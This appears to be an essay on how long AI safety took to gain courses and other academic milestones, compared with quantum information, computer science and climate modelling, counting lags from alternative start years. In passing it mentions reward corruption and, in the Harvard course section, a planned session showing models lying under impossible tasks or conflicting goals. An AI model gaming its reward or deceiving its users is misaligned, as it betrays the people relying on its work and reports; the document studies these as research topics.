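# How long AI safety took to get its first courses, textbooks, workshops and conferences, compared with quantum information, computer science and climate modelling

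## The four fields and the years from which to count

AI safety is research on keeping AI systems, including much more capable future ones, from causing serious harm through misbehaviour, loss of control or misuse. Only a handful of people worked on it at the start of this century. Students can now take courses in it, and researchers hold workshops and conferences under its name. Other subjects also grew from a few people with a shared problem into something universities teach, and some took far longer than others. Comparing the dates of these steps in AI safety with those in quantum information, computer science and climate modelling gives a rough idea of whether AI safety formed quickly.

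People trying to build AI safety as a field have a practical reason to ask how long fields take to develop. Muehlhauser (2017), in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, studied bioethics, cryonics, molecular nanotechnology and several other cases for the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy. He chose cases partly for their resemblance to what he called the "nascent" research on risks from advanced AI, as it stood in mid-2016. He came away thinking that funders have already tried most of the obvious methods (paying for workshops, conferences, fellowships, courses, professorships and research centres) and that these methods often work. This is an impression rather than a measured rate, because he studied only bioethics fairly thoroughly and describes the other case studies as quicker and more impressionistic. It also doesn't tell funders how long to wait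 for results. He found that fields differ enormously in who paid for them and in how much of their growth came from deliberate building rather than outside events.

AI safety has become a model for building other fields. In October 2025 guneyulasturker, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, credited effective altruists, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good, with the first significant efforts to build AI safety. The writer expected similar efforts to begin soon for AI welfare, the study of whether AI systems have interests that matter morally. This is one person's opinion, but a typical waiting time would help people plan such efforts.

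### What the four fields study

The central problem of AI safety is how to get a machine that may be more capable than its makers to do what they want. In *AGI Safety Literature Review*, Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) found several clusters of problems that recurred across the research agendas of the time. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system that matches or exceeds people across a wide variety of mental tasks.) These include value specification, which means giving a system the right goals, and corrigibility, which means getting the system to cooperate when its designers try to fix a mistake. The field is still small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that it had about 400 full-time workers in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025, including people who work on governance and other non-technical questions. The estimate is based on a list of known organisations,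 and readers named some that were missing, so the true figure is probably a bit higher.

Quantum information is the study of what one can store, send and compute with systems that obey quantum mechanics, such as single atoms or photons. Its best-known goal is the quantum computer. Ordinary computers struggle to simulate quantum systems because the work grows exponentially with the number of particles. *The Birth of Quantum Computing*, a chapter in a 2021 Cambridge University Press book, gives the example of a ten-atom molecule that might take 64 times as long to analyse as a four-atom one. A quantum computer, which itself follows quantum rules, might avoid that growth. The field also covers cryptography, where the laws of physics protect a secret key from eavesdroppers.

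Computer science studies which problems a machine can solve and how quickly, how to design the machine, and how to write its programs. Historically, the stored-program computer, which keeps its instructions in the same memory as its data, has unified the field. A single such machine can do any job that somebody writes a program for.

Scientists cannot run a controlled experiment on the whole Earth, so they have relied on models of the climate based on theory (Edwards 2011, *History of climate modeling*). Since the 1950s the main kind has been the general circulation model, a program that divides the atmosphere into a grid of boxes, computes how air, heat and moisture pass between them, and advances the simulation a few minutes or hours at a time. The model's climate is the average over many simulated years. Simpler models, some of which can be solved by hand, treat the Earth as a single point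 that takes in sunlight and gives off heat.

### Lags, and why one start year is not enough

A lag is the year of a milestone minus the field's start year. If a field started in year $s$ and reached the milestone in year $m$, then

$$\text{lag} = m - s.$$

The lag is negative if the milestone came first.

The start year, $s$, is hard to choose. In quantum information, for example, historians can defend either of two events as the start. In 1981 the physicist Richard Feynman proposed, at a meeting at MIT's Endicott House, that a computer based on quantum mechanics might solve physicists' problems more efficiently than a classical one. In April 1994 Peter Shor, a mathematician at Bell Labs, found a way for a quantum computer to factor large numbers quickly. In August 1994 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held a conference on quantum computation in Gaithersburg, Maryland.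 The conference's lag is 13 years counted from Feynman's proposal and zero counted from Shor's result. The choice of start year can therefore make the field look slow or instant, with no error in the arithmetic.

The solution is to count from two start years and report both results. The early start year is the year from which work on the field's central problem continued without a break. This excludes the brilliant forerunners, found in almost every field, whose work nobody followed up for decades. The late start year is the year of the result or publication after which outside researchers entered in large numbers. There is no threshold for "large numbers", so choosing this year requires judgement, which turns out to be hard for AI safety.

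The milestone year $m$ can also shift, because people disagree about what counts as a course or a conference. In bioethics, for example, a 1972 survey of 102 American medical schools received 94 replies. None of the 94 schools required a course in medical ethics. About a third offered an elective, 56 touched on the subject inside other courses, such as social or legal medicine, and 15 said they taught none. (The figures come from Baker's 2013 history of medical ethics, which Muehlhauser quotes.) How many of these schools taught medical ethics in 1972 depends on whether one counts only the electives or also the 56 schools that covered it in other courses.

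The strict count admits only items devoted to the field and meant for that purpose; the loose count admits partial or borderline cases. Everything on the strict count is also on the loose one, so the first loose item can never come later than the first strict item. Two start years and two counts give up to four lags per milestone. The longest uses the strict count and the early start, and the shortest uses the loose count and the late start. The distance between them is

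$$(m_{\text{strict}} - m_{\text{loose}}) + (s_{\text{late}} - s_{\text{early}}).$$

When the possible starting years are far apart, a single figure for how long the field took depends more on the choice of definitions than on the field.

### AI safety: 2000 and 2016

In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. It later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which describes itself as the first organisation to work on aligning superhuman AI as a technical problem. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a page on one person's wiki, Timelines, gives the founding date as 27 July.

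MIRI's founding in 2000 is an awkward starting point, because the institute may not have begun with AI safety as its purpose. According to MIRI's own history, the founding goal was to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and Yudkowsky realised only between 2000 and 2003 that aligning such a machine with humane values would be a problem. On that account alone, the institute's first purpose was nearly the reverse of AI safety. But its tax filings for 2000–2006, according to Timelines, gave the purpose as creating "a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", where "Friendly" meant benevolent towards people. The founders probably wanted both and took some time to see how badly the two goals might conflict. In any case, work on safety had begun by June 2001, when the institute published *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. Yudkowsky (2001) set out in it the design features and cognitive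 architecture that he thought a benevolent AI would need. Counting from 2000 may therefore start a year too early, or three years on the harshest reading, which is a tolerable error.

A stronger objection to starting in 2000 is that the institute did little research for a long time. Open Philanthropy's understanding was that for several years it mainly explained the problems of AI safety to others, through public writing, contact with intellectuals and a yearly summit, and that it made technical research its main focus only in 2013. Anyone who counts only technical research as work on the central problem should therefore start in 2013, which would shorten every early lag for AI safety by 13 years. But stating a problem carefully is also work on it, especially when nobody has agreed what the problem is. That work continued without a break between the two dates, though it was sparse and mostly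 Yudkowsky's. It includes the 2001 document, his 2004 paper "Coherent Extrapolated Volition", his chapters for a book on global catastrophic risks published in 2008, and a first research workshop in November 2012.

The case for an earlier start rests on two famous warnings. *Historical Roots (1950–2015)*, a chapter in an online introduction to the field, credits the mathematician Norbert Wiener with stating the control problem in 1960. Wiener feared that a machine might pursue a literal goal faster than its operators could follow, so that they would learn too late when to switch it off. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good added the intelligence explosion, arguing that a machine able to design better machines would be the last invention people need make, provided it stayed docile enough to control. (Some reference lists, including the one in Everitt and colleagues, date Good's essay to 1966.)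 Both warnings are recognisably about the field's central worries, but they seem to have had no early successor. Among the sources Everitt and colleagues list for the intelligence explosion, Good's essay is the earliest and the next is from 1993. One citation list can't prove that nobody wrote on the subject for 27 years, but it fits the usual account that people admired the idea without pursuing it. Counting from 1965 would add 35 years to every AI safety lag, and the field did not exist for most of those years.

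The late start is "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues published in 2016. Everitt and colleagues place it among a few agendas, from OpenAI, DeepMind and MIRI, that tried to bring "lofty" problems about AGI down to concrete problems in machine learning. Its topics were ones that a machine-learning researcher could start on the following week:

- negative side effects, or damage done on the way to a goal
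- reward corruption, where a system gets its score without doing the task
- scalable oversight, or supervision when human checks are expensive
- safe exploration, or learning by trial without a disastrous trial
- distributional shift, where a system meets conditions unlike those in its training

The obvious alternative to 2016 as a starting year is 2014, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. Everitt and colleagues cite the book on their first page for the claim that AGI raises serious safety concerns, and they say that the field grew significantly after a survey from the same year. Bostrom's book gave outsiders a reason to care, but researchers also need tasks to enter a field, and the 2016 paper provided them. Counting from 2014 would in any case lengthen the late lags by only two years.

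Paper counts are a stronger objection to 2016 than Bostrom's work is. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counts the AI safety papers accepted at machine-learning and AI-ethics venues. There were 34 in 2020 (0.5% of all accepted papers), 160 in 2023, 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%), so the count more than tripled between 2023 and 2024. Of all the safety papers, 97.1% appeared at mainstream venues rather than ethics ones, so the newcomers were mostly machine-learning researchers. These were the people Amodei, Olah and colleagues had written for, but they arrived late. On a plain reading of "entered in numbers", the late start year ought to be about 2023.

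There are two reasons to keep 2016 anyway. First, the late start year is the year of a result or publication, and no paper from 2023 obviously set off the rush. According to MIRI's history, extinction risk was discussed far more widely that year because of the success of ChatGPT, which is a product rather than a paper. Second, starting in 2023 would make the lag of every earlier milestone negative, and the figures would then mostly record how long ChatGPT took to appear. The drawback of keeping 2016 is a mismatch with quantum information, where the crowd came within months. Any late lag for AI safety includes up to seven years in which people could have entered the field but few did.

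*A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, charts the field as a series of events, and its data also fit the pair of dates. Work on foundations and strategy fell from 67% of the events in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026, while technical safety rose to about 60%. This shift is consistent with a field that a few theorists started and machine-learning researchers later filled.

### Quantum information: 1981 and 1994

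*The Birth of Quantum Computing* names the 1981 meeting, which about 50 physicists and computer scientists attended, as the proper birthplace of the subject because of Feynman's proposal there. The chapter also traces the idea that quantum processes could represent digital information back through the 1970s, when researchers at IBM and MIT worked out reversible computing, or computation that can run backwards. A quantum computer needs this because quantum processes are reversible. Paul Benioff, a physicist at Argonne National Laboratory, has a better claim to priority than Feynman because he published a quantum-mechanical model of a computer in 1980. Choosing between 1980 and 1981 changes each lag by one year, which is about the error to expect in any of these dates, and 1981 has the advantage that its meeting became a reference point for a later series of meetings on physics and computation.

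The more serious alternative to 1981 is 1985, when the Oxford physicist David Deutsch published a paper describing the quantum Turing machine, a general model of what any quantum computer could do. Anyone who thinks a field begins when its basic object is defined will start there, which would shorten the early lags by four years. The case for 1981 depends on whether work continued between the two dates, and it seems to have done so, barely. Feynman's talk appeared in print in 1982, and in 1985 he followed it with a much more detailed proposal for building a quantum computer.

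Shor (2022), in *The Early Days of Quantum Computation*, shows how thin the subject was. He was a senior at Caltech while Feynman was preparing the 1981 talk and heard nothing about it. In the late 1980s he heard Charles Bennett speak at Bell Labs about BB84, a quantum method for sharing secret keys. He tried an open problem, gave up, and did not think about quantum computing again until 1992, when Umesh Vazirani came to speak about quantum Turing machines. Vazirani and Ethan Bernstein had a problem on which a quantum computer seemed to do better than a classical one, but Shor found it contrived. Dan Simon then came up with a problem that was also contrived but showed a much larger advantage. Shor was on the programme committee of the 1994 Symposium on Theory of Computing, one of the two most prestigious conferences in theoretical computer science, but the committee was not persuaded and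 rejected Simon's paper over Shor's objections.

Shor's result changed their minds because it applied to a real problem. Simon had used a Fourier transform, a mathematical tool for detecting repetition, to find the period of a function. Shor knew that the discrete logarithm problem also comes down to finding a period, but on a large torus instead of Simon's many-dimensional cube. Some public-key cryptosystems, which protect messages between parties who have never met, are secure only as long as nobody can solve that problem efficiently. Shor solved it in April 1994, gave a talk on a Tuesday, and solved factoring later the same week. By the weekend Vazirani had phoned him about it. Within about six months, audiences at number theory, atomic physics and computer science meetings had heard of the algorithm, and it led to the Gaithersburg conference. No other late start year among the four fields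 has such direct evidence.

One could still argue for a slightly later date, although factoring had already drawn in both the people who doubted that long quantum computations were feasible and the people who answered them. At a meeting in Santa Fe that May, Rolf Landauer objected that a quantum computer running $N$ steps would need each step to be accurate to about one part in $N$. Experimental physicists thought this impossible for a billion steps. Shor and others answered soon afterwards with quantum error-correcting codes, and an experimentalist might well say that the field became worth entering only then. Counting from then would shorten the late lags by a year or two.

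### Computer science: 1945 and 1949

In June 1945 John von Neumann, a mathematician advising the builders of the ENIAC, an early electronic computer, wrote a report describing the stored-program computer as a design for the ENIAC's planned successor, the EDVAC. Maurice Wilkes, who was rebuilding the computing laboratory at Cambridge, got hold of a copy for one night in May 1946. He could not copy it, so he stayed up half the night to read it. He then designed a machine based directly on the report and called it the EDSAC in homage.

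Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers is the strongest forerunner in any of the four fields. Turing defined an abstract machine that can carry out any computation, and logicians took up the theory at once and never dropped it. If the central problem of computer science is what machines can compute in principle, the early start year is 1936 and every early lag grows by nine years. The argument for 1945 is that the field's courses, textbooks and societies grew up around actual machines and programming them, and the war interrupted work on those machines. Cambridge set up its computing laboratory in 1937 with Wilkes as assistant director, but the military took over the premises in 1939 and he left to work on radar. In 1946 he took up von Neumann's report. Development was continuous from then on. Von Neumann and Herman Goldstine circulated reports on planning and coding in 1947 and 1948,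 and computer groups everywhere had copies. Choosing 1945 means defining the field by actual machines, and a theorist could reasonably disagree.

The late start is less contentious. The EDSAC ran on 6 May 1949 and was the first computer to offer a practical computing service, so people who had no interest in building computers could now use one. Within about six weeks Wilkes had noticed that getting programs right was much harder than it looked, and he set his research student David Wheeler to making programming less error-prone. Outsiders could work on that problem without building a computer. Wheeler's way of organising subroutines (reusable pieces of program) went into IBM's model 701 in 1953. In Japan, Toshiba and Tokyo University gave their first computer the same instruction code as the EDSAC so that it could use the Cambridge library, and Wilkes did not hear about it for years. Choosing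 the EDSAC stretches the definition of the late start a little, because it is a machine rather than a publication, but it counts as a result.

### Climate modelling: 1950 and 1956

In 1950 the meteorologist Jule Charney, von Neumann and their colleagues used the ENIAC to compute the first weather forecasts made on an electronic computer. The forecasts looked one day ahead and covered part of the globe. The main question in dating climate modelling is whether to count them as part of the field.

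Before them, Lewis Fry Richardson's 1922 book *Weather Prediction by Numerical Process* described nearly everything that numerical forecasting needed except a computer. According to Edwards, the Norwegian physicist Vilhelm Bjerknes had written down the equations for the motion of the air, and during the First World War Richardson worked out how to solve them approximately on a grid. In his only test of the method, an error in the input data made the predicted change in surface pressure 150 times larger than the recorded one. His method also let small numerical errors grow from step to step. Meteorologists abandoned numerical modelling for the next two decades, so Richardson clearly fails the test of continuity.

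The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius is another forerunner, if "climate model" is taken broadly. In 1896 he calculated by hand that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by 5–6°C. This work also stopped. By the early twentieth century most scientists had rejected the carbon dioxide theory, wrongly supposing that water vapour swamped the effect, and Guy Callendar revived it only in 1938.

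Work continued without a break from 1950. Edwards writes that the quick success of computerised forecasting led almost immediately to attempts to model the circulation of the whole atmosphere. Norman Phillips, at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, finished the first such model in mid-1955 and published it in 1956. It ran on a computer with one kilobyte of main memory. Phillips used a grid of 17 by 16 points and two layers of air, with any eddy that left the eastern edge coming back in on the west. He let the model settle for 130 simulated days and then ran it for 31 more. It produced large-scale wind patterns like those of the real atmosphere. Historians commonly treat it as the first general circulation model, and often as the beginning of climate modelling.

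*Weathering numerical models*, a talk on the programme for 13 July 2026 at the joint annual meeting of the European Society for the History of Science and the History of Science Society, disputes the second half of that. It argues that seeing the beginning of climate modelling in Phillips's experiment is "anachronistic", based on a comparison with earlier forecasting models and an analysis of the funding application for the laboratory that followed, the Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory. On this view, the researchers involved saw the new model as a continuation of numerical weather forecasting, but they used it in a new way. Modellers had previously only made predictions, and could now vary one factor at a time to see how each contributed to a pattern in the atmosphere. The talk traces that change to contact with another group, who simulated the atmosphere physically by spinning heated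 fluid in a tank. The two groups published in the same journals, went to the same conferences and worked in the same laboratories.

Edwards gives some independent support for the last point. He quotes Phillips as saying that the tank experiments "almost forced" him to conclude that one could predict the gross features of the circulation without specifying the heating in great detail. The broader claim is about how the participants saw their work. A historian can fairly insist on that, but it does not settle whether a field was founded, because people rarely know that they are founding one.

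The dispute matters less for counting lags than it might seem to. If Phillips and his colleagues were continuing numerical forecasting, their work follows without a break from the ENIAC forecasts, and 1950 becomes a better early start. The year 1956 only has to be the year of a publication after which outsiders entered the field, and they did. According to *1955-65*, a page in an online history of these models, Yale Mintz began designing them at the University of California, Los Angeles, in the late 1950s. Cecil Leith started at the Livermore laboratory in 1960, a group at the UK Meteorological Office had begun by the early 1960s, and the US National Center for Atmospheric Research followed in 1964. Outsiders therefore entered over eight years, much closer to the pace of AI safety after 2016 than to that of quantum information after Shor.

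The 1950 date for climate modelling depends on reading the history roughly as the talk does. *1955-65* dates the first continuing effort to build a general circulation model to 1955, when Joseph Smagorinsky took charge of a new section at the US Weather Bureau. If forecasting is a separate subject, the early start for climate modelling is 1955, which is close to the late start, and every early lag is five years shorter. Either way, the early climate modellers could use meteorology's journals and meetings from the start, so the difference between the strict and the loose count is unusually important for them.

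### The eight years

Computer science and climate modelling are not fully independent cases, since von Neumann contributed to both and climate modelling could not exist without computer science. The three older fields are also too few to show what is normal.

Counting from the late start year instead of the early one shortens every lag in a field by the same amount, which is 16 years for AI safety and 4 for computer science. This makes AI safety look 12 years faster relative to computer science. If AI safety looks five years slower than computer science to reach a milestone on the early count, it looks seven years faster on the late one. The comparison with quantum information shifts by only three years, so it depends much less on the choice of start year.

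| Field | Early start year | Event | Late start year | Event | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 2000 | Founding of the Singularity Institute | 2016 | "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" | 16 |
| Quantum information | 1981 | Feynman's talk at Endicott House | 1994 | Shor's factoring algorithm | 13 |
| Computer science | 1945 | Von Neumann's EDVAC report | 1949 | EDSAC begins to run | 4 |
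| Climate modelling | 1950 | Weather forecasts on the ENIAC | 1956 | Phillips's general circulation model | 6 |

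## First university courses

The first university course in a subject is a useful date because it reflects two decisions that are hard to fake: somebody decided there was enough material to fill a term, and a department agreed to count the class towards a degree. Here, a university course means a class given for credit at a university, with a syllabus devoted to the field. Nearly all the early classes in AI safety fall short on the credit or the syllabus.

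### Reading groups, seminars and mixed courses

Credit is the easier criterion to check. The University of Utah's *Course Syllabus* describes a seminar on human-AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. Students read research papers and discuss them in assigned roles, and 30% of the mark depends on how well they analyse and discuss the papers. CUEA ran a project-based AI safety reading group with its own syllabus. Its sessions were probably much like Utah's, but the Utah students get a grade, so theirs is a university course. A student reading group is at most a structured curriculum, like the online programme AGI Safety Fundamentals, and belongs in neither count here, however good its reading list.

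Speaker seminars are harder to classify. A different guest talks each week, and students get credit mainly for attending. Nobody teaches the subject from the beginning or checks that students have learned it. But the definition requires only credit and a syllabus devoted to the field, so the strict count includes a speaker seminar if the series as a whole is about the field. Many people would disagree, and excluding these seminars could change the date of AI safety's first course by up to five years.

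Many courses mix AI safety with ethics, law and economics. A course is in the strict count if at least half of its sessions are on AI safety, and in the loose count if fewer are. The cutoff is arbitrary, but the important cases are not close to it.

Even the loose count should require more than one session. Evans (2018), in *AI Control Problem*, taught a single session on controlling advanced AI on 29 October 2018, as part of a general AI seminar. If that counted as a course, so would any AI course that once spent an hour on Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning, and the date of the first AI safety course would be meaningless.

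### AI safety: the spring of 2018

Chad DeChant began teaching COMS W3995 at Columbia University on 17 January 2018. In *AI Safety, Ethics, and Policy*, DeChant (2018) required students to have taken an advanced class in AI or a related subject, and warned them to expect much more reading, writing and discussion than in most computer science classes. They wrote a paper of five or six pages before spring break, then completed a longer research paper or a programming project, and took a final exam.

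It is less clear how much of the course was about AI safety. DeChant started with Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and the class read all fifteen chapters in four sessions. They also read sceptics, including Paul Allen's article "The singularity isn't near" and four blog posts by Ed Felten that made a similar case. The course then turned to regulation, unemployment, biased algorithms, autonomous weapons and whether robots might deserve rights. The economist Joseph Stiglitz came to talk about AI and income distribution.

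The schedule for Columbia University's course lists 26 sessions with a topic, leaving out the introduction, the student presentations and a day lost to snow. Four were on Bostrom's book and two had "AI Safety" in the title. For one of those two, the class read "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the 2016 paper that marks the field's late start date, and a paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine works out what a person wants instead of starting from a fixed goal. The other was a guest lecture by Jeannette Wing, with readings on formal methods, which are used to prove mathematically that a system meets its specification. These six sessions make up 23% of the total. Even adding the sessions on explaining a model's decisions, on national security and on autonomous weapons brings the total only to nine, or 35%, so the course belongs in the loose count.

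Eleven weeks after DeChant's first class, Dorsa Sadigh opened a seminar at Stanford whose whole title was AI safety. Sadigh (2018), in *CS 521*, gave credit to students who attended six of eight talks, and the page mentions no other work. Eight talks took place in all, and two more on the timetable fell through. The speakers covered:

- the engineering of self-driving cars at Lyft
- adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a model misclassifies them
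- keeping data private and results trustworthy when a company rents someone else's computers for machine learning
- who should decide how far a car puts its passengers' safety ahead of other people's
- learning a goal from human judgements when nobody can write the goal down
- proving that cars and other machines containing neural networks behave correctly
- why a government would struggle to regulate AGI
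- robots that stay within safe limits while they learn

Under the definition used here, AI safety covers present systems as well as much more capable future ones, so a talk about preventing a car from crashing counts. CS 521 therefore meets the strict standard, and the strict date is 2018. A serious objection is that many people in the field care mainly about systems that might escape human control, and only two of the eight talks were about very capable systems. Paul Christiano of OpenAI spoke on learning goals, and a justice of the California Supreme Court spoke on regulating AGI. Two in eight is about the same share as DeChant's six in 26. On this narrower view, both classes belong on the loose count, and the strict date would be later.

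Neither course page mentions a previous run or plans for another. One run is enough to date a first course, but it is weak evidence that a university had committed to teaching the subject, because departments often let a keen instructor try a course once.

An earlier course may exist, but it is unlikely to have been on the technical side of AI safety, because there was so little to assign. DeChant listed four readings for the session on "Concrete Problems", two required and two optional, and the oldest were from 2016. An instructor in 2014 would have had *Superintelligence*, some papers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and not much else that a computer science department would recognise. An earlier date is quite plausible for the loose count. DeChant also assigned *Moral Machines*, by Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, a 2008 book about teaching robots right from wrong. Somebody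 could have built a class around that book ten years before Columbia's, and it would have qualified about as well for the loose count. The loose date is therefore best read as "2018 or earlier".

### What came after

Courses did not multiply after 2018. The next one with a clear date came from Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell directs. Russell's *CHAI 2020 Progress Report* (2020) mentions a graduate course on how to make decisions on behalf of many people, which he taught in spring 2020 with professors of economics and philosophy.

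The subject follows from the centre's approach. Its researchers study assistance games, in which a machine tries to help a person whose preferences it does not know and has to infer them from what the person does. With two people who want different things, the machine also has to decide whose wishes to favour. One classic answer is the economist John Harsanyi's theorem. It assumes that each person, and society as a whole, makes choices by maximising expected utility (the average of how good the outcomes are, weighted by their probability), and that society never goes against a preference everybody shares. Society's utility must then be a weighted sum of everyone's:

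$$W = \sum_i w_i u_i$$

Here $u_i$ is person $i$'s utility and $w_i$ is the weight that person gets. The theorem assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities, which real people don't. Russell reports that the centre generalised it to people with different beliefs. This problem is important for AI safety, but philosophers and economists worked on it long before AI existed, so a course on only this problem belongs on the loose count.

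Teaching picked up only in 2023. The instructor of a graduate course on alignment in the winter of 2024 believed it was the fifth time a major university had taught the subject as a regular course. Of the other four, only one was more than six months old. This count comes from one person's knowledge rather than a survey, but someone designing such a course has a good reason to look for others to copy. At most one of the two 2018 classes can be among those four, so the instructor was evidently using a test about as narrow as the one in the objection to CS 521. By that test, the first course came no later than the first half of 2023, and the strict lag would be at most 23 years from the early start and seven from the late one, instead of 18 and two.

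The same instructor's plan for the course helps explain why there had been so few. The literature had mostly developed outside universities, and many basic ideas were scattered across the internet in forms that were hard to absorb or evaluate. On subjects with good papers, such as robustness or working out what goes on inside a neural network, students presented the papers and the class discussed them. Elsewhere the instructor had to lecture, often on topics that no similar course had covered. About half the term covered idealised models of a very powerful AI, such as a perfect planner, which nobody can build but which allow precise statements about how such a system would behave. The rest covered practical techniques for large language models. Preparing such a course takes much longer than preparing one from a textbook, and few academics have a reason to do it.

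Later courses were more specialised. Elad Hazan taught *AI Safety & Alignment*, an advanced seminar at Princeton University, in 2023 or later. Its reading list leaves out fairness and ethics, half of what DeChant had to fit into one class, because other Princeton courses covered them. Hazan still filled the term with readings on rewards and goals, attacks on models, game theory and criticism of the whole idea of AI risk. Peter Henderson's advanced seminar at Princeton in spring 2025, *COS 598A*, focused on the safety risks of current systems and whether existing safeguards are good enough (Henderson, 2025).

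By the autumn of 2025 Harvard had an AI safety course, *CS 2881R*, for graduate students who already knew machine learning and could write proofs. Barak (2025) planned 13 sessions, and a group of students was to present an experiment at each lecture. In an early experiment, students put "You are X" in front of a model's prompt, where a program chose X from 10,000 well-known names. The program gives each name a score $P_X$ and picks it with probability proportional to $e^{P_X}$. After each trial it raises the scores of names that led to better answers on a benchmark, so it learns which persona makes the model perform best. For a later session, on scheming, the plan was to give a model impossible tasks or conflicting goals and show how these lead it to lie.

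The Harvard course also includes topics outside safety, with one session on the economic effects of AI and another on military uses and surveillance, both of which DeChant had covered. But nearly all the rest is about safety, so the course easily qualifies under the strict count.

DeChant's guests were mostly professors, while all ten on Barak's schedule worked at AI companies or at independent research groups (Redwood Research and Apollo Research). Barak also works at OpenAI, which he disclosed on the course page as a possible conflict of interest. A university that wants to teach AI safety still has to bring in much of the expertise from outside. The shortage of in-house expertise probably held courses back before 2023 as much as any lack of student interest.

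All of these are single courses, mostly for graduate students in computer science. None of them amounts to a degree in AI safety.

### Quantum information: 1978 or 1997

The physicist John Preskill first taught quantum computation at Caltech in 1997–98, over two terms. According to Preskill's *Course Information for Physics 219/Computer Science 219 Quantum Computation*, he taught it again the next year with Alexei Kitaev, and it grew to three terms in 2000–01. Caltech listed it again for spring 2026. The course covers how to compress quantum information and send it through noisy channels, quantum cryptography, algorithms, and the error-correcting codes that protect a quantum computer from its surroundings. Preskill aimed it at physicists, mathematicians, computer scientists and engineers, and thought they might manage without a previous course in quantum mechanics.

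Preskill's course is an easy case for the strict count. He wrote six chapters of lecture notes for the first run, 321 pages in all, and put them online. He added a chapter on error correction in 1999 and one on topological quantum computation in 2004, and he was still revising the notes in March 2026. The chapter on fault tolerance (computing reliably with unreliable parts) has never appeared in typeset form. Lecture notes aren't a textbook under the definitions used here, but students anywhere could learn the field from them.

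Preskill claims only to have taught the first such course at Caltech. News of Peter Shor's factoring algorithm spread so quickly in 1994 that someone elsewhere may well have taught one earlier. An earlier course would shorten the lag from the late start by three years at most. A course in autumn 1994 would also have had a large gap, because the error-correcting codes that answered Rolf Landauer's doubts about precision came later. By 1997 Preskill could teach both why a quantum computer would be useful and why one might work.

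By the loose count, the first quantum information course was Digital Physics, a graduate course that Edward Fredkin taught at MIT in the spring of 1978, three years before the meeting that marks the field's early start. Fredkin had dropped out of Caltech, learned about computers in the Air Force and made a fortune from a company that sold film scanners. *The Birth of Quantum Computing* recounts that he spent the academic year 1974–75 back at Caltech, where he learned quantum mechanics from Richard Feynman and taught Feynman about computers in return.

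Fredkin's announcement described the course as an inquiry into how physics and computation are related. It covered models of computation that obey simple physical laws, the least energy a computation needs, cellular automata (grids of cells that all update by the same rule) and a digital version of the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics. It ended with metaphysics and the origin of the universe. In class, Fredkin shared his intuitions about the nature of reality, and the students tried to turn them into proofs.

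One student, Bill Silver, wrote his term paper on the properties of what is now the Fredkin gate. The gate takes three bits, $C$, $I_1$ and $I_2$. If $C$ is 0, the other two pass straight through, and if $C$ is 1, they swap places:

$$O_1 = (1-C)\,I_1 + C\,I_2, \qquad O_2 = (1-C)\,I_2 + C\,I_1$$

$C$ comes out unchanged, so feeding the outputs through a second Fredkin gate recovers the original bits. An ordinary AND gate can't be reversed this way, because an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. The Fredkin gate can still do an AND gate's job. Setting $I_2 = 0$ gives $O_2 = C \times I_1$, which is AND. Setting $I_1 = 0$ and $I_2 = 1$ gives $O_2 = 1 - C$, which is NOT. AND and NOT are enough to build any digital circuit, so the reversible logic that quantum computers need can also do ordinary computing.

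On the strict count, Digital Physics clearly isn't a course in quantum information. Fredkin wanted to know whether the universe might be a kind of digital computer, and he taught quantum mechanics as one of the things such a computer would have to reproduce. Feynman, by contrast, proposed using quantum systems to do the computing. Nothing in the announcement suggests that the course covered storing information in a quantum state.

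The class goes on the loose count because of the work that followed from it. In November 1978 Fredkin and a colleague, Tommaso Toffoli, sent the US defence research agency, DARPA, a proposal for low-power computers that cited both Fredkin's lecture notes and Silver's term paper, and DARPA funded it. In 1980 Fredkin decided to hold a conference on physics and computation, which became the 1981 meeting at Endicott House, and he recruited Feynman to give the keynote. Unlike the forerunners that nobody followed up, the class was part of a continuous line of work that led to the founding of the field, and some of what it taught is still in use.

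Fredkin's Digital Physics is on the loose count for quantum information only because of what happened later; nobody could have said in 1978 that it belonged to the field. By the same reasoning, a 1990s class on the ethics of robots would be on the loose count for AI safety if it had led to the founding of the Singularity Institute. Such a class would be much harder to find, because nobody has written the history of AI safety in that much detail. The loose count therefore favours fields with more thorough historians, by giving them earlier dates. Without Fredkin's course, the loose date for quantum information would be 1997.

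### Computer science: 1946

In autumn 1946 Columbia University began two graduate courses in computing for credit. Wallace Eckert taught Machine Methods, which had an astronomy course number, and Herb Grosch taught Numerical Methods as Engineering 281. Both worked at the Watson Scientific Computing Laboratory and held faculty posts. According to Columbia University's *Engineering 281*, these are widely regarded as the first computer science courses anywhere, though a university is not the most neutral source on its own history. Grosch taught Engineering 281 until 1950, Eckert continued it until 1957, and Ken King then took over.

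These early courses might not be recognised as computer science today. No stored-program computer existed anywhere in 1946. Grosch's course, as a 1951 bulletin describes it, covered mathematical tables, interpolation, simultaneous equations, matrices, least squares and how errors build up in a long calculation. It had no programming in the modern sense. Eckert's notes show that as late as 1954 students did much of their laboratory work on a calculating punch and machines for sorting and merging punched cards.

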